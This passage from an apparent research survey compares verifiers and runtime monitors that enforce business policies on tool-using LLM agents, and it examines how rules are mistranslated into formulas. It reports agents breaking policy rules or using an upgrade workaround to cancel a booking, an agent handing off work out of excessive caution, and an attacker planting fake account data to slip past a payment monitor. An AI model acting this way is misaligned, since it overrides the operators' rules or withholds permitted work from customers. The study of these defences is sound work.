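PolicyGuard's checks added much less overhead than those in The Verifier Tax. They raised the cost of 200 airline runs from $10.83 to $13.08 with GPT 5.4, from $47.07 to $50.26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from $18.48 to $19.86 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Costs therefore rose by 7% to 21%, whereas token use at least doubled in The Verifier Tax. PolicyGuard had no planner and called its verifier only between one and two times per task.

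The customer still has to wait for the checks. The median check of a permitted call took 8 seconds with GPT 5.4, 11 with Claude and 19 with Gemini. Checking increased the average task time from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4, and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. When the smaller GPT 5.4-mini checked GPT 5.4's calls, the median check time fell to 2.6 seconds, but the share of tasks solved in all four runs fell from 58% to 52%.

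PolicyGuard's messages may not explain its better results, because the verifier in The Verifier Tax also gave reasons. One of its rejections told the agent to verify the customer's identity before modifying a booking, which is the kind of missing step that PolicyGuard names. The two studies also differ in the strength of their models, what the verifier could see and how they defined success. Kang and colleagues tested versions without the conversation, without the checklist and without the policy text, but not one that made the same decisions without explaining them.

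The comparison with ToolGuard, which returns fixed error messages, comes closest to testing whether specific messages help. Agents using ToolGuard needed 1.5 to 2.3 times as many extra turns as agents using PolicyGuard. Specific messages may have saved guesswork, but ToolGuard also blocked more calls, which would lengthen conversations by itself. In a second control, GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls using the same policy and checklist. It solved 50% of the tasks in all four runs, compared with 46% without a review and 58% with PolicyGuard, so the separate verifier contributed more than the extra instructions did.

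Sapien's results show more clearly how agents respond to a block, because its messages had the same form in two very different benchmarks. On Toolathlon, it blocked 233 calls, and the agent resolved 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, it blocked 54 calls across all four models, and the agents followed only 17 of them (31%) with a permitted call. Of the 20 AgentDojo runs with a block, 11 failed.

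Tiffany and colleagues attribute the low figure to the fact that, on AgentDojo, Sapien mostly blocked the one action the task required, such as sending a particular email or changing a payment. These runs involved no attacks. When a faulty policy forbade the required action, no explanation could help, and the agent repeated the call or gave up. Recovery therefore depends on the message, the model, and whether there is a permitted way to complete the task. A system such as Soteria, which verifies the whole plan first, can detect that there is no permitted way before the agent has changed anything.

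## Tool-using agents whose whole plan is verified first

Soteria, which He and colleagues published in November 2026, combines a proof about the whole plan with a check of each tool call. Before the model calls any tool, a verifier tries to prove that the model's plan obeys every rule, whatever the tools return.

### Contracts and formulas

Each tool has a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its output. A payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. Policy rules are formulas about the whole trace. The rule about flown flights reads

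∀ c : Cancel. ∃ c′ : NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Here c′ ≺ c means that call c′ came before call c. A formula can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup, so the model can't make it up.

A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy and the tools' documentation. People then correct the draft and go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that every rule about changing data has a formula, as long as the trace of calls contains enough information to test it. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of three benchmarks. The airline policy became 24 formulas, the retail policy 33, and the rules for Toolathlon's file and document tasks 41.

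### The plan as a graph

A Soteria plan is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are stages of the work. Each arrow between stages carries at most one action. It can also carry a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must hold before the agent may take that arrow. For reservation RES123, the faulty cancellation plan that never checks for flown flights looks like this:

| Stage | Action | Next stage |
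|---|---|---|
| Look up | resv ← details of RES123 | Check age |
| Check age | hrs ← hours since the booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | none | Cancel if hrs ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | cancel RES123 | Done |

"Done" and "Not permitted" are the two end points.

Because the same procedures recur, Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans that it has already verified. For example, a request to cancel a reservation and refund the money becomes a short plan that calls a cancellation sub-plan and then a refund sub-plan. The verifier checks the short plan using each sub-plan's contract, without rechecking the steps inside. Some steps need judgment, such as choosing among several flights. The plan can leave these to a language model and state a condition the answer must meet, such as that the flight has enough seats. The verifier assumes the condition holds, and the system tests it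 once the model answers.

### Following every path at once

The verifier works with a symbolic state, a formula Σ(s) that describes all the data the agent could have when it reaches stage s. The initial formula contains only the condition that the reservation ID is valid. For an arrow from s with guard g, the verifier takes Σ(s) ∧ g and adds the action's postcondition. At "Cancel", the formula therefore includes the lookup's postcondition on resv and the condition hrs ≤ 24. If several arrows lead to one stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or".

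The program verifier Dafny uses these formulas to check contracts, progress and policy. To check contracts, it must prove that Σ(s) ∧ g implies the precondition of the tool the plan calls at that point.

To prove progress, Dafny must show that each stage can be reached with some possible data, and that the agent can always leave a stage that isn't an end point. At a branch with guards g₁ to gₙ, the second condition requires that Σ(s) implies g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ. The guards hrs ≤ 24 and hrs > 24 cover every case. If the model had written "fewer than 24" and "more than 24", a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, so the verifier would reject the plan.

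To check the policy, the verifier logs the calls the plan would make, with each call's position, inputs and result. It also tracks which tools' outputs went into each variable. At every end point, it tests the policy formulas against this log. On the path to "Done", the log contains a cancellation but no check for flights already flown, so the proof fails.

The model receives a diagnosis that identifies the broken formula, and it has eight retries to repair the plan. The repaired plan must both add the missing call and cancel only if the call returns "true", because the passenger may have already flown.

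### Carrying out the plan

During execution, the model receives the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, the branch that leads to cancellation disappears. The model can still call any tool, so a monitor tests each proposed call against the formulas, using the actual values. The test takes very little time because it needs no solver. If the monitor blocks a call, the model can look for another route in the flowchart, but if there is none, it has to find a way forward by itself.

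Soteria also has a strict mode, which permits only the calls that the plan lists for the current stage. If the customer also asks about a second reservation, the ordinary mode allows the lookup because it breaks no rule, but the strict mode blocks it because it isn't in the plan.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon. They compared it with an unguarded agent, AgentSpec, a judge model built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, and a runtime monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. A run counted as a success if the agent completed the task and broke no formula. For each model, the table gives the highest completion rate and the highest success rate among the four baselines. These two rates may come from different baselines. Soteria's completion and success rates are equal because none of its runs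 broke a formula.

| Tasks | Model | Best baseline: completed | Best baseline: success | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% |
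| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

According to the paper's summary, success rates are 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best baseline's, and the table shows the same range. The smallest gain, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Toolathlon, amounts to two more successful tasks. The largest is for Claude Opus 4.6 on retail tasks.

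Soteria's gains are smaller when runs are scored only on whether they completed the task. By that measure, it beat the best baseline in seven of the twelve rows, tied in three and lost in two. Much of its lead in success therefore comes from baseline runs that completed the task but broke a formula.

Opus's large gain on retail tasks appears on both measures, and it came mostly from overcoming excessive caution. In one task, where a customer wanted to exchange an item, the unguarded Opus agent made 11 lookups, identified the right product, and then transferred the customer to a person. Among tasks that required a change, Opus made the expected one in only 57% without a guard, and in all of them when it had a plan that named the change and its arguments.

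Most of these figures come from a single run per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but cut the planning retries from eight to three to save money. Soteria's average success rate was 50.8%, against 48.0% for AgentSpec and 35.2% for the unguarded agent. The confidence intervals of Soteria and AgentSpec overlap, so with this model and three retries, Soteria had no clear advantage over a good set of single-call rules.

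### What 100% conformance measures

Soteria had 100% conformance with every model on every benchmark, while no baseline exceeded 93%. But He and colleagues define conformance by the same contracts and formulas that the monitor enforces, so the perfect score follows from the design, as it did for Agent-C. This doesn't apply to two Toolathlon formulas, which require the agent to read a file back after writing or editing it. No monitor can enforce such a liveness rule by blocking calls, so Soteria verifies that the plan includes the step and checks again when the task ends. The perfect score on those two formulas is therefore some evidence of how the agents behaved.

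The score doesn't measure whether the formulas match the policy, and some don't. The airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formulas accept either amount in either case. They also let any insured passenger cancel, whereas an example plan in the paper's appendix requires the reason to be health or weather. None of the 24 airline formulas requires the customer's agreement to a booking, because the trace doesn't include the conversation.

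One case shows how hard it can be to determine what the policy allows. An unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Yet the benchmark gave the run full credit for its final database, which suggests that the benchmark's reference solution also includes the upgrade. An agent could also use this workaround without breaking any of the formulas, if it looked up the reservation again after the upgrade and had checked for flown flights.

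He and colleagues also corrected wrong formulas and added missing ones while they audited the results. Fixing a wrong rule is sensible, but it means they settled the scoring rules partly after seeing the runs. They had translated their formulas into AgentSpec's notation for the comparison, and they don't report whether they made the same corrections to AgentSpec's rules.

### Which part did the work

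He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks to measure what each contributes. The first row repeats the unguarded agent's results from the main test.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Success | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 48% | 34% | 52% | 28% |
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
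| Plus sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
| Plus monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Each of the 50 tasks accounts for two percentage points. Writing a plan added five successes for GPT-5.4-mini and two for Gemini. Verifying the plan, the paper's central idea, added one success for GPT-5.4-mini and none for Gemini. The monitor added five for GPT-5.4-mini and twelve for Gemini. For Gemini, it eliminated the violations without changing the completion rate.

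Verification alone has little effect because nothing forces the model to follow the verified plan. Even with sub-plans, 20% of GPT-5.4-mini's runs and 42% of Gemini's broke a rule when there was no monitor. The experiment lacks a version with the monitor but no plan, which would show how much a plan helps an agent recover after the monitor blocks an action. He and colleagues claim this help with recovery as their main advantage over ordinary monitors.

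Sub-plans made it much easier to produce a plan that passed verification. In a separate test with GPT-5.4-mini, they shortened the median plan from 11 stages to 8. The model produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 planning turns with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them. It succeeded on the first attempt in 33 turns with sub-plans and 14 without, and repair produced the rest. Without sub-plans, the plans that still failed mostly broke policy rules and kept breaking them across retries, because fixing the violations meant redesigning the plan. With sub-plans, most of the remaining errors were faulty syntax, which is easier to correct from an error message.

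### Costs and limits

On airline tasks, Soteria cost 1.7 times as much as the unguarded agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.7 times as much with Gemini 3 Flash. The model writes a new plan each time the customer replies. With three of the four models, planning cost about twice as much as carrying out the plan. Depending on the model, planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, and at least 5 to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns.

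On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, Soteria cost less than the unguarded agent with all four models. With Opus, the average cost per task fell from $0.97 to $0.43, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, 8 of 43 (18.6%) instead of 13 (30.2%). The cost per completed task therefore fell much less, from about $3.20 to $2.30. The guarded agents may have attempted less, since with Gemini, file writes dropped from 281 to 62 while reads hardly changed.

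Soteria can verify only plans without cycles. Dafny may also fail to prove that a correct plan is correct, and the model then uses up retries on it.

### Other systems that verify in advance

Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check something before execution, but most of these need a finite workflow graph specified in advance. In Soteria, the model writes a new graph for each request. Four other systems divide the work differently. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) helps ordinary people plan their week. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), a case study from J.P. Morgan, tests whether a language model can write the formal description itself. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) and *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verify workflows, which fix the order of an agent's steps for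 many future tasks.

| System | What it verifies | When | Source of the formal description |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan | One schedule against a user's rules | Before the user accepts it | A language model; the user confirms the rules in English |
| J.P. Morgan case study | One written plan against its goal | Before execution | A language model |
| Agentproof | A developer's workflow graph | Before deployment | A program reads the graph from the code; people write the policies |
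| Lean4Agent | A workflow of model steps, later also its runs | Before deployment and after each run | A language model |

In VeriPlan, GPT-4 extracts rules from the user's request, writes them in temporal logic using templates, and translates them back into English for the user to confirm. GPT-4 also writes a schedule and translates it into the language of PRISM, a model checker (a program that tests a formula in every state a system can reach). VeriPlan sends any broken rules back to GPT-4, which has three attempts in total. The user can set a slider for each rule, and a lower setting makes VeriPlan more likely to skip that rule when it checks the schedule.

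Users confirm a sentence, so they can miss an error in the formula behind it. For example, one of the templates turns a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 pm into a formula that only requires the party to happen eventually, so a party on Thursday would also satisfy it.

Twelve people tried VeriPlan with and without its main parts. They rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone for plan quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the plans were correct, so the study shows only that people liked having the check. In the version that did not let participants correct the rules, five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their rules.

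Ramani and colleagues did measure correctness. They gave a language model an English description of a planning problem and a proposed plan. The model translated both into the language of NuSMV, another model checker, and wrote a formula for the goal. NuSMV checked whether the plan was valid. For comparison, the same language model also evaluated the plan directly.

| Model | Method | No verdict | Accuracy of the verdicts |
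|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.6% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgment | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgment | 0% | 99.6% |

Both models were less accurate with the model checker NuSMV than without it. If cases without a verdict count as errors, GPT-5 was right about 89% of the time with NuSMV and 99.6% of the time without it, and using NuSMV took three times as long. NuSMV makes no mistakes about the description it receives, but the model under test wrote that description. Some of GPT-5's descriptions passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. Ramani and colleagues argue that formal checking is still valuable because direct judgments carry no guarantee. However, NuSMV's guarantee covers only the translated plan, and the agent would execute the original.

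Agentproof avoids this problem by extracting the graph from the code with an ordinary program. It supports four common toolkits for building agents, including LangGraph and CrewAI. One of its test workflows is meant to sort incoming email, draft replies and send them, but the developer forgot to connect the drafting step for normal-priority messages to the sending step. Agentproof reports the dead end and prints the path that leads to it. A runtime monitor would not detect the error until a normal-priority email arrived, and might miss it even then, because stopping breaks no rule.

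Agentproof also checks that every step can eventually reach an exit and that the workflow includes a person's approval. It converts rules about the order of steps into automata, then explores every combination of a workflow step and an automaton state. This covers every path through the graph, whatever the language model decides at each branch. But Agentproof ignores the conditions on the branches, so it may report a violation on a path that no real run could take.

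Xavier and colleagues tested it on 18 workflows of their own. It found structural defects in five and a missing human approval step in ten. They had planted defects in the workflows, so these numbers don't show how common such faults are in practice. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds for a graph with 5,000 nodes, while the test workflows had at most 12.

Its rule language enforces less than the rules appear to require. The deployment rule requires approval after a deployment, but the automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment occurs before the approval. An agent that deployed once and never obtained approval would pass.

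Lean4Agent works on the instructions that a workflow gives a language model at each step. A model annotates every step with what it needs and what it should produce, and the proof checker Lean verifies that earlier steps supply what later ones need. In one faulty workflow for fixing software bugs, each step started with an empty conversation, so the step meant to verify the fix couldn't see the evidence it referred to from an earlier step.

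The proof for a Lean4Agent workflow shows that the instructions are consistent with each other, but it assumes that each step behaves as annotated. A runtime gate doesn't rely on that assumption about the model, so verifying a workflow gives a much weaker guarantee than checking an action at runtime.

Verification still seems useful. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they picked three that passed verification and three that failed, then ran them with five other models. On 50 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI research papers, the figures were 36.6% and 27.5%. Each group had only three workflows, so part of the difference may come from other qualities of the workflows chosen. The annotations were fairly reliable. People found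 36 errors in 1,460 of them, and correcting the errors changed none of the verdicts.

Lean4Agent can also repair a workflow after a failed run. It compares the run with the annotations to find the step that violated its annotation, and a language model rewrites that part. On the software problems, this raised the share solved from 58.3% to 65.7%. Some of that gain would probably have come from any second attempt, because the system saw the results of the software's tests before retrying the same problems, and part of the repair used no formal guidance. The comparison is cleaner on the paper questions, where the system received no test results. Among 20 questions that the models had first answered wrongly, repair guided by the annotations fixed about 22%, and a rewrite without them fixed about 15%.

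## How often the formal specification is wrong

A checker's guarantees hold only if its rules match what people meant. People corrected Soteria's formulas clause by clause, but many systems leave most of the translation into formulas to a language model.

### One sentence, two formulas

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, give an example from a telecom company's policy. The agent must always check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The rule should therefore be that a request implies an overdue bill:

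send_payment_request → overdue

A language model instead produced a ban on sending payment requests while a bill is overdue:

send_payment_request → ¬overdue

Both formulas are well formed, and both refer to a real tool and a real fact. But the second gets every case wrong.

| Bill | Policy | Compiled rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue | Request allowed | Request blocked | False block |
| Not overdue | Request forbidden | Request allowed | False acceptance |

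This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in recorded conversations where an unguarded agent had completed its task. A company would soon notice these refusals, but it could easily overlook the false acceptances, because a request sent to a customer with no overdue bill causes no error message.

Running the formula through a solver doesn't expose the mistake either. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a formula with "<" where it should have ">". Both the correct and incorrect versions can be satisfied, so the solver returns the same verdict for each.

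Omitting a condition also causes false acceptances. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, removed single conditions from rules that guarded simulated infrastructure changes. When the small model Qwen3-4B proposed the changes, the complete rules let no unsafe change through, but without the authorization condition, 8.3% of decisions led to an unsafe change.

### The source of the 24.8% to 34.2% figure

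Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower figure is GPT-4o's score without extra training. The higher is Gemma 2 27B's score after training on the benchmark's own examples, which was the best result of the five models tested. The others were o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2.

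The benchmark has 145,918 pairs of English descriptions and PDDL files, generated from templates. It covers Blocksworld, Gripper and Floor Tile, in which robots paint tiles. The model received the domain file, which defines each action's preconditions and effects, and had to write only the objects, the initial state and the goal.

GPT-4o's files were readable PDDL in 96.1% of cases and described a solvable problem in 94.4%, but they matched the text in only 24.8%. A planner would therefore have found a plan for the wrong problem in about 70% of cases.

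Comparing the files line by line would not have worked, because the same goal can be written in many ways. With only two blocks, A and C, the goal on(A, C) already implies that C is on the table, A is clear and the hand is empty. A file that lists all four facts has the same meaning as one that lists only the first. Zuo and colleagues therefore test equivalence in three steps:

1. They turn each file into a graph that links every fact to the objects it mentions.
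2. They add to the goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. They search for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The test provably accepts a file if and only if the file describes an equivalent problem. If the text asks for "a tower of height 3" without naming the blocks, the test accepts any choice of blocks.

Many of the errors had little to do with understanding the task. The models often added object types, which are common in other versions of Blocksworld and Gripper but absent from the files they were given. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the types. The 24.8% figure therefore partly reflects how 2024 models formatted their output, and it doesn't measure how well models translate a company's policy.

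### Results with newer models

In early 2025, *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* still found that most of twenty models struggled to turn instructions into fully correct PDDL. Balyo and Chrpa (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, report much better results with models from 2025. Six models translated goals that video game testers had written in informal English. Each model was correct more than 92% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96%.

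This task was easier in one respect, because the models translated only goals, using a prompt the researchers had refined over several rounds. The improvement over *Planetarium* therefore can't be attributed to better models alone. Describing the actions as well is harder. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) found that when models wrote complete PDDL descriptions, performance fell as the English input became more natural.

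Temporal logic shows a similar pattern. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write a formula for the same sentence, uses automata to find where the formulas differ in meaning, and guides the generators towards a common answer. It reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered test sets, but only after 48.43% of the benchmark data had been removed because of ambiguities and inconsistencies. A company can't simply remove the ambiguous parts of its policy. For driving law, the main obstacle was matching the law's wording to the basic facts that a formula can refer to.

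At 96% accuracy per rule, a 24-rule policy would have about a 38% chance (0.96²⁴) of being entirely correct if errors were independent.

### Rejecting rules that cannot work

NOMOS, released in October 2026, checks for rules that could never work. A program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model turns each clause into one or more candidate rules. The model may specify only which tools to block and when, and it must choose the condition from a list that people prepared. In earlier tests without this restriction, some rules blocked exactly the cases the policy permitted. The model translates the policy five times, and a program then compares every candidate with the tools' published descriptions.

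Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, to compile the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The program found these defects:

| Defect | Example | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | The agent must identify the customer before using the lookup that identifies customers | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands approval for reading data | The customer must approve a flight-status check | 5 | 0 |
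| The condition needs an input that the tool doesn't have | A rule about insurance guards the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can satisfy the condition | The agent must authenticate the customer, but has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | A clause about one procedure blocks all calls | 11 | 2 |

NOMOS repaired or rejected these candidates, merged duplicates from the five translations, and dropped those missing from most translations. This left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. One of the retail rules would have made every conversation fail.

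A stronger language model made some of the same mistakes. One of the airline rules it wrote required authentication, which no tool could provide, so the rule would have blocked every call.

These checks can't catch the rule about overdue bills, which runs without errors but has the wrong meaning. NOMOS therefore also replays its rules on recorded conversations of an unguarded agent. It flags a rule for a tool if the rule would have refused at least 90% of that tool's calls in successful runs. The replay flagged the ban on payment requests but none of the final airline or retail rules.

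To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of reference rules by hand and used it to count violations among calls that change data. They also ran the agent on Gemma 4.

| Domain | Violations: no gate | With NOMOS | Safe success: no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 32.4% | 47.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks with the compiled rules and 42.8% when the gate enforced the hand-written ones, so automatic compilation did not lower task success here. People still did part of the formalization by writing the 34 conditions available across three domains, the code that evaluates each one, and tables listing the tools that can satisfy each condition and the inputs it reads.

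One surviving error shows how hard it is to audit a rule. The airline forbids changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows a cabin upgrade. Both changes use the same tool, and the compiled rule blocked both. The hand-written reference rule had the same error, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it. Using a judge model to check the refusals against the full policy did.

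Other rules were missing. The compiler extracted candidates from only 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12. Of the 40 retail violations that got through, 21 broke two clauses that had no compiled rule. NOMOS also checks rules one at a time, so two rules that each block the other's prerequisite can both pass.

Repairing a rule can also make it too strict. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one rule never fired because it checked an input that the guarded tool didn't have. NOMOS replaced the rule's condition with a broader one. Successful attacks then fell from 15 of 105 cases to none, but the agent's success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

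### Comparing independent translations

Another way to find errors is to formalize the same text twice and look for disagreements. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) uses this method to create compliance tests for agents from written manuals.

In one example, a company's manual says that employees should get hardware from the warehouse if it is in stock. A language model invents a case, such as a request for a monitor that is in stock, and writes checks for it. One check forbids the agent from creating a purchase order. Separately, the language model writes a world model that lists when each tool may run and what that tool changes.

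The solver Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. It first looks for a sequence that passes all the checks but violates a precondition in the world model. Such a sequence suggests that a check is missing or the world model is too strict. Then, for each check, it looks for a sequence that only that check rejects, which would suggest that the check is too strict or the world model too loose. A judge model decides what to change, and the search repeats for up to five rounds.

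MANTRA generated 703 test cases with GPT 5.4, of which 285 (41%) made it into the final benchmark. The share ranged from 71% for the τ²-bench airline policy to 26% for a cabin-safety manual of 16,644 words. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed automatically and removed 12, some because a check required exact wording. They found no case in which the model made the same mistake in both versions.

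Agreement doesn't prove that a translation is right, since the same model wrote both versions and could misread a sentence the same way twice. The search also misses conflicts that need more than 16 calls. A company that wanted to enforce its manual would need people to settle the unresolved cases, which a benchmark can discard.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, describes a system that checks statements against a policy. A language model formalizes the policy, with optional guidance from people. To check a statement, the system translates it into logic several times and compares the translations for logical equivalence. An and colleagues report soundness above 99%, but that figure doesn't count valid statements that the system failed to certify. The system checks text, so it would need a further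 layer to control sequences of tool calls.

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a formula back into English, formalize the English again and compare the two formulas. If they differ, the system diagnoses which translation step went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested the method on two Texas legal codes, one on transportation and one on parks and wildlife.

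### Testing a description on tasks with known answers

Neither method shows whether a description of the world gives the right results. *Extracting Verified Action Theories from Informal Specifications via Explanation-Guided Refinement* (Vasileiou, Nguyen and colleagues, KR 2026) tests this directly, with ten solvable and ten unsolvable tasks for each domain. A correct set of preconditions and effects must allow a plan for every solvable task and none for the unsolvable ones.

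Suppose the language model writes that stack(x, y) requires x to be on the table. Picking up x removes it from the table, so the agent can never stack anything. A solver finds that a simple stacking task has no solution and extracts a minimal set of conflicting statements, meaning that removing any one of them would end the conflict. Here the set contains the effect of picking up x and the requirement for stacking it. The system sends the model a message that at least one of these statements is wrong. If a task that should be unsolvable has a plan, the message instead lists the statements that make the plan work.

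The tests covered six domains. To simulate poor documentation, Vasileiou and colleagues randomly removed, added or reversed 40%, 60% or 80% of the preconditions and effects in the English descriptions. GPT-5.2 had ten rounds to produce a correct specification. With these explanations, it succeeded in 15 of the 18 combinations of domain and damage level. When it learned only which task had failed, it succeeded in 3. In 12 of the others, its final specification solved none of the ten solvable tasks because it had made the rules so strict that almost no action was possible.

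All three failures with explanations were in the disguised version of Blocksworld. At the two lower damage levels, the final rules allowed plans for all ten solvable tasks, but also for four to seven of the unsolvable ones. A checker using these rules would accept impossible actions.

The rules were corrected without manual edits, but someone had to supply the vocabulary and 20 tasks with known answers. The same tasks were used to guide the repairs and to measure the result, so a "correct" version may still be wrong in situations the tasks don't cover. For a company policy, the equivalent would be a set of cases that the policy's owner has marked as permitted or forbidden.

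### False alarms in recorded runs

A rule can match its sentence and still block harmless work if the trace lacks the facts it needs. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, measured this by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic. They wrote five general rules, each of which required approval before a type of risky action:

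- deleting or cancelling something
- turning off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data out
- changing a setting or operating a device

The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. But they also fired on 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). This false-positive rate was 11.1% for travel tasks and 79.2% for banking tasks, where most legitimate requests involve a payment or a similar action.

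In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, so the rule "no payment without approval" forbade every payment. The rule would make more sense in τ-bench, where the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

The general payment rule fired on 44.0% of harmless banking runs. A more specific rule, which fired only if the payee had never appeared in the account's earlier data, reduced this to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat the new rule in 94% of the runs it flagged by planting one line that looked like account data. This attack failed once the rule counted a payee as known only if the agent's own lookup had returned it, and the change added no false alarms.

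The code that labels each call can also be wrong. An early version treated "ack" in a tool's name as a sign of approval, so it matched unrelated Slack tools.

Replay is a good way to compare rules because it tests every rule on the same calls without running a model again. But it can't show how an agent would have reacted to a block. The recorded agent continues as if it had not been blocked, whereas a live agent might ask for approval, find another route or give up. The 29.3% is therefore the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm, and the share of tasks that would fail could be much lower.

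In replay, NOMOS's confirmation rule blocked 5 of the 6 bookings that the unguarded agent had made in successful airline runs. But when the gate ran live, the agent's overall success on airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, because the agent could ask the customer and try again.

A block in a successful run isn't always a false alarm, because the benchmark's scoring misses some violations. Under the reference rules of Yu and colleagues, 52 of the 239 retail runs that succeeded without a gate contained such a violation.

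### When a rule calls for judgment

A rule such as "change the booking only if the customer agrees" leaves open what counts as agreement and how much one "yes" covers. An agent might announce three changes, receive a single "yes" and carry out all three. NOMOS requires a new confirmation for each change. Under that reading, 66.3% of the unguarded agent's airline changes broke a rule. If one "yes" covers everything the agent announced, the figure is 36.8%. The policy also requires the agent to list the details before asking, but neither NOMOS nor the reference rules can check whether it does.

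*FOL-Proof* (2026) checks a translation by deriving the possible readings of the original sentence. It certifies a formula that is equivalent to at least one of them and abstains if the check is inconclusive. If the sentence is ambiguous, a certified formula may have a meaning that the company didn't intend, so the policy's owner still has to choose the intended reading.

A judge model can read the conversation and decide whether the customer agreed, but it is less reliable on facts that a program can compute. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 160 calls that their reference rules had assessed. When the judge saw only the clauses that the rules covered, it disagreed with the rules on 77 calls. Of these disagreements, 43 came from different interpretations of the confirmation clause. In another 30, the judge was wrong about the facts. For example, it rejected cancellations made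 23 hours after booking, although the limit was 24 hours. The reference rules were wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved.

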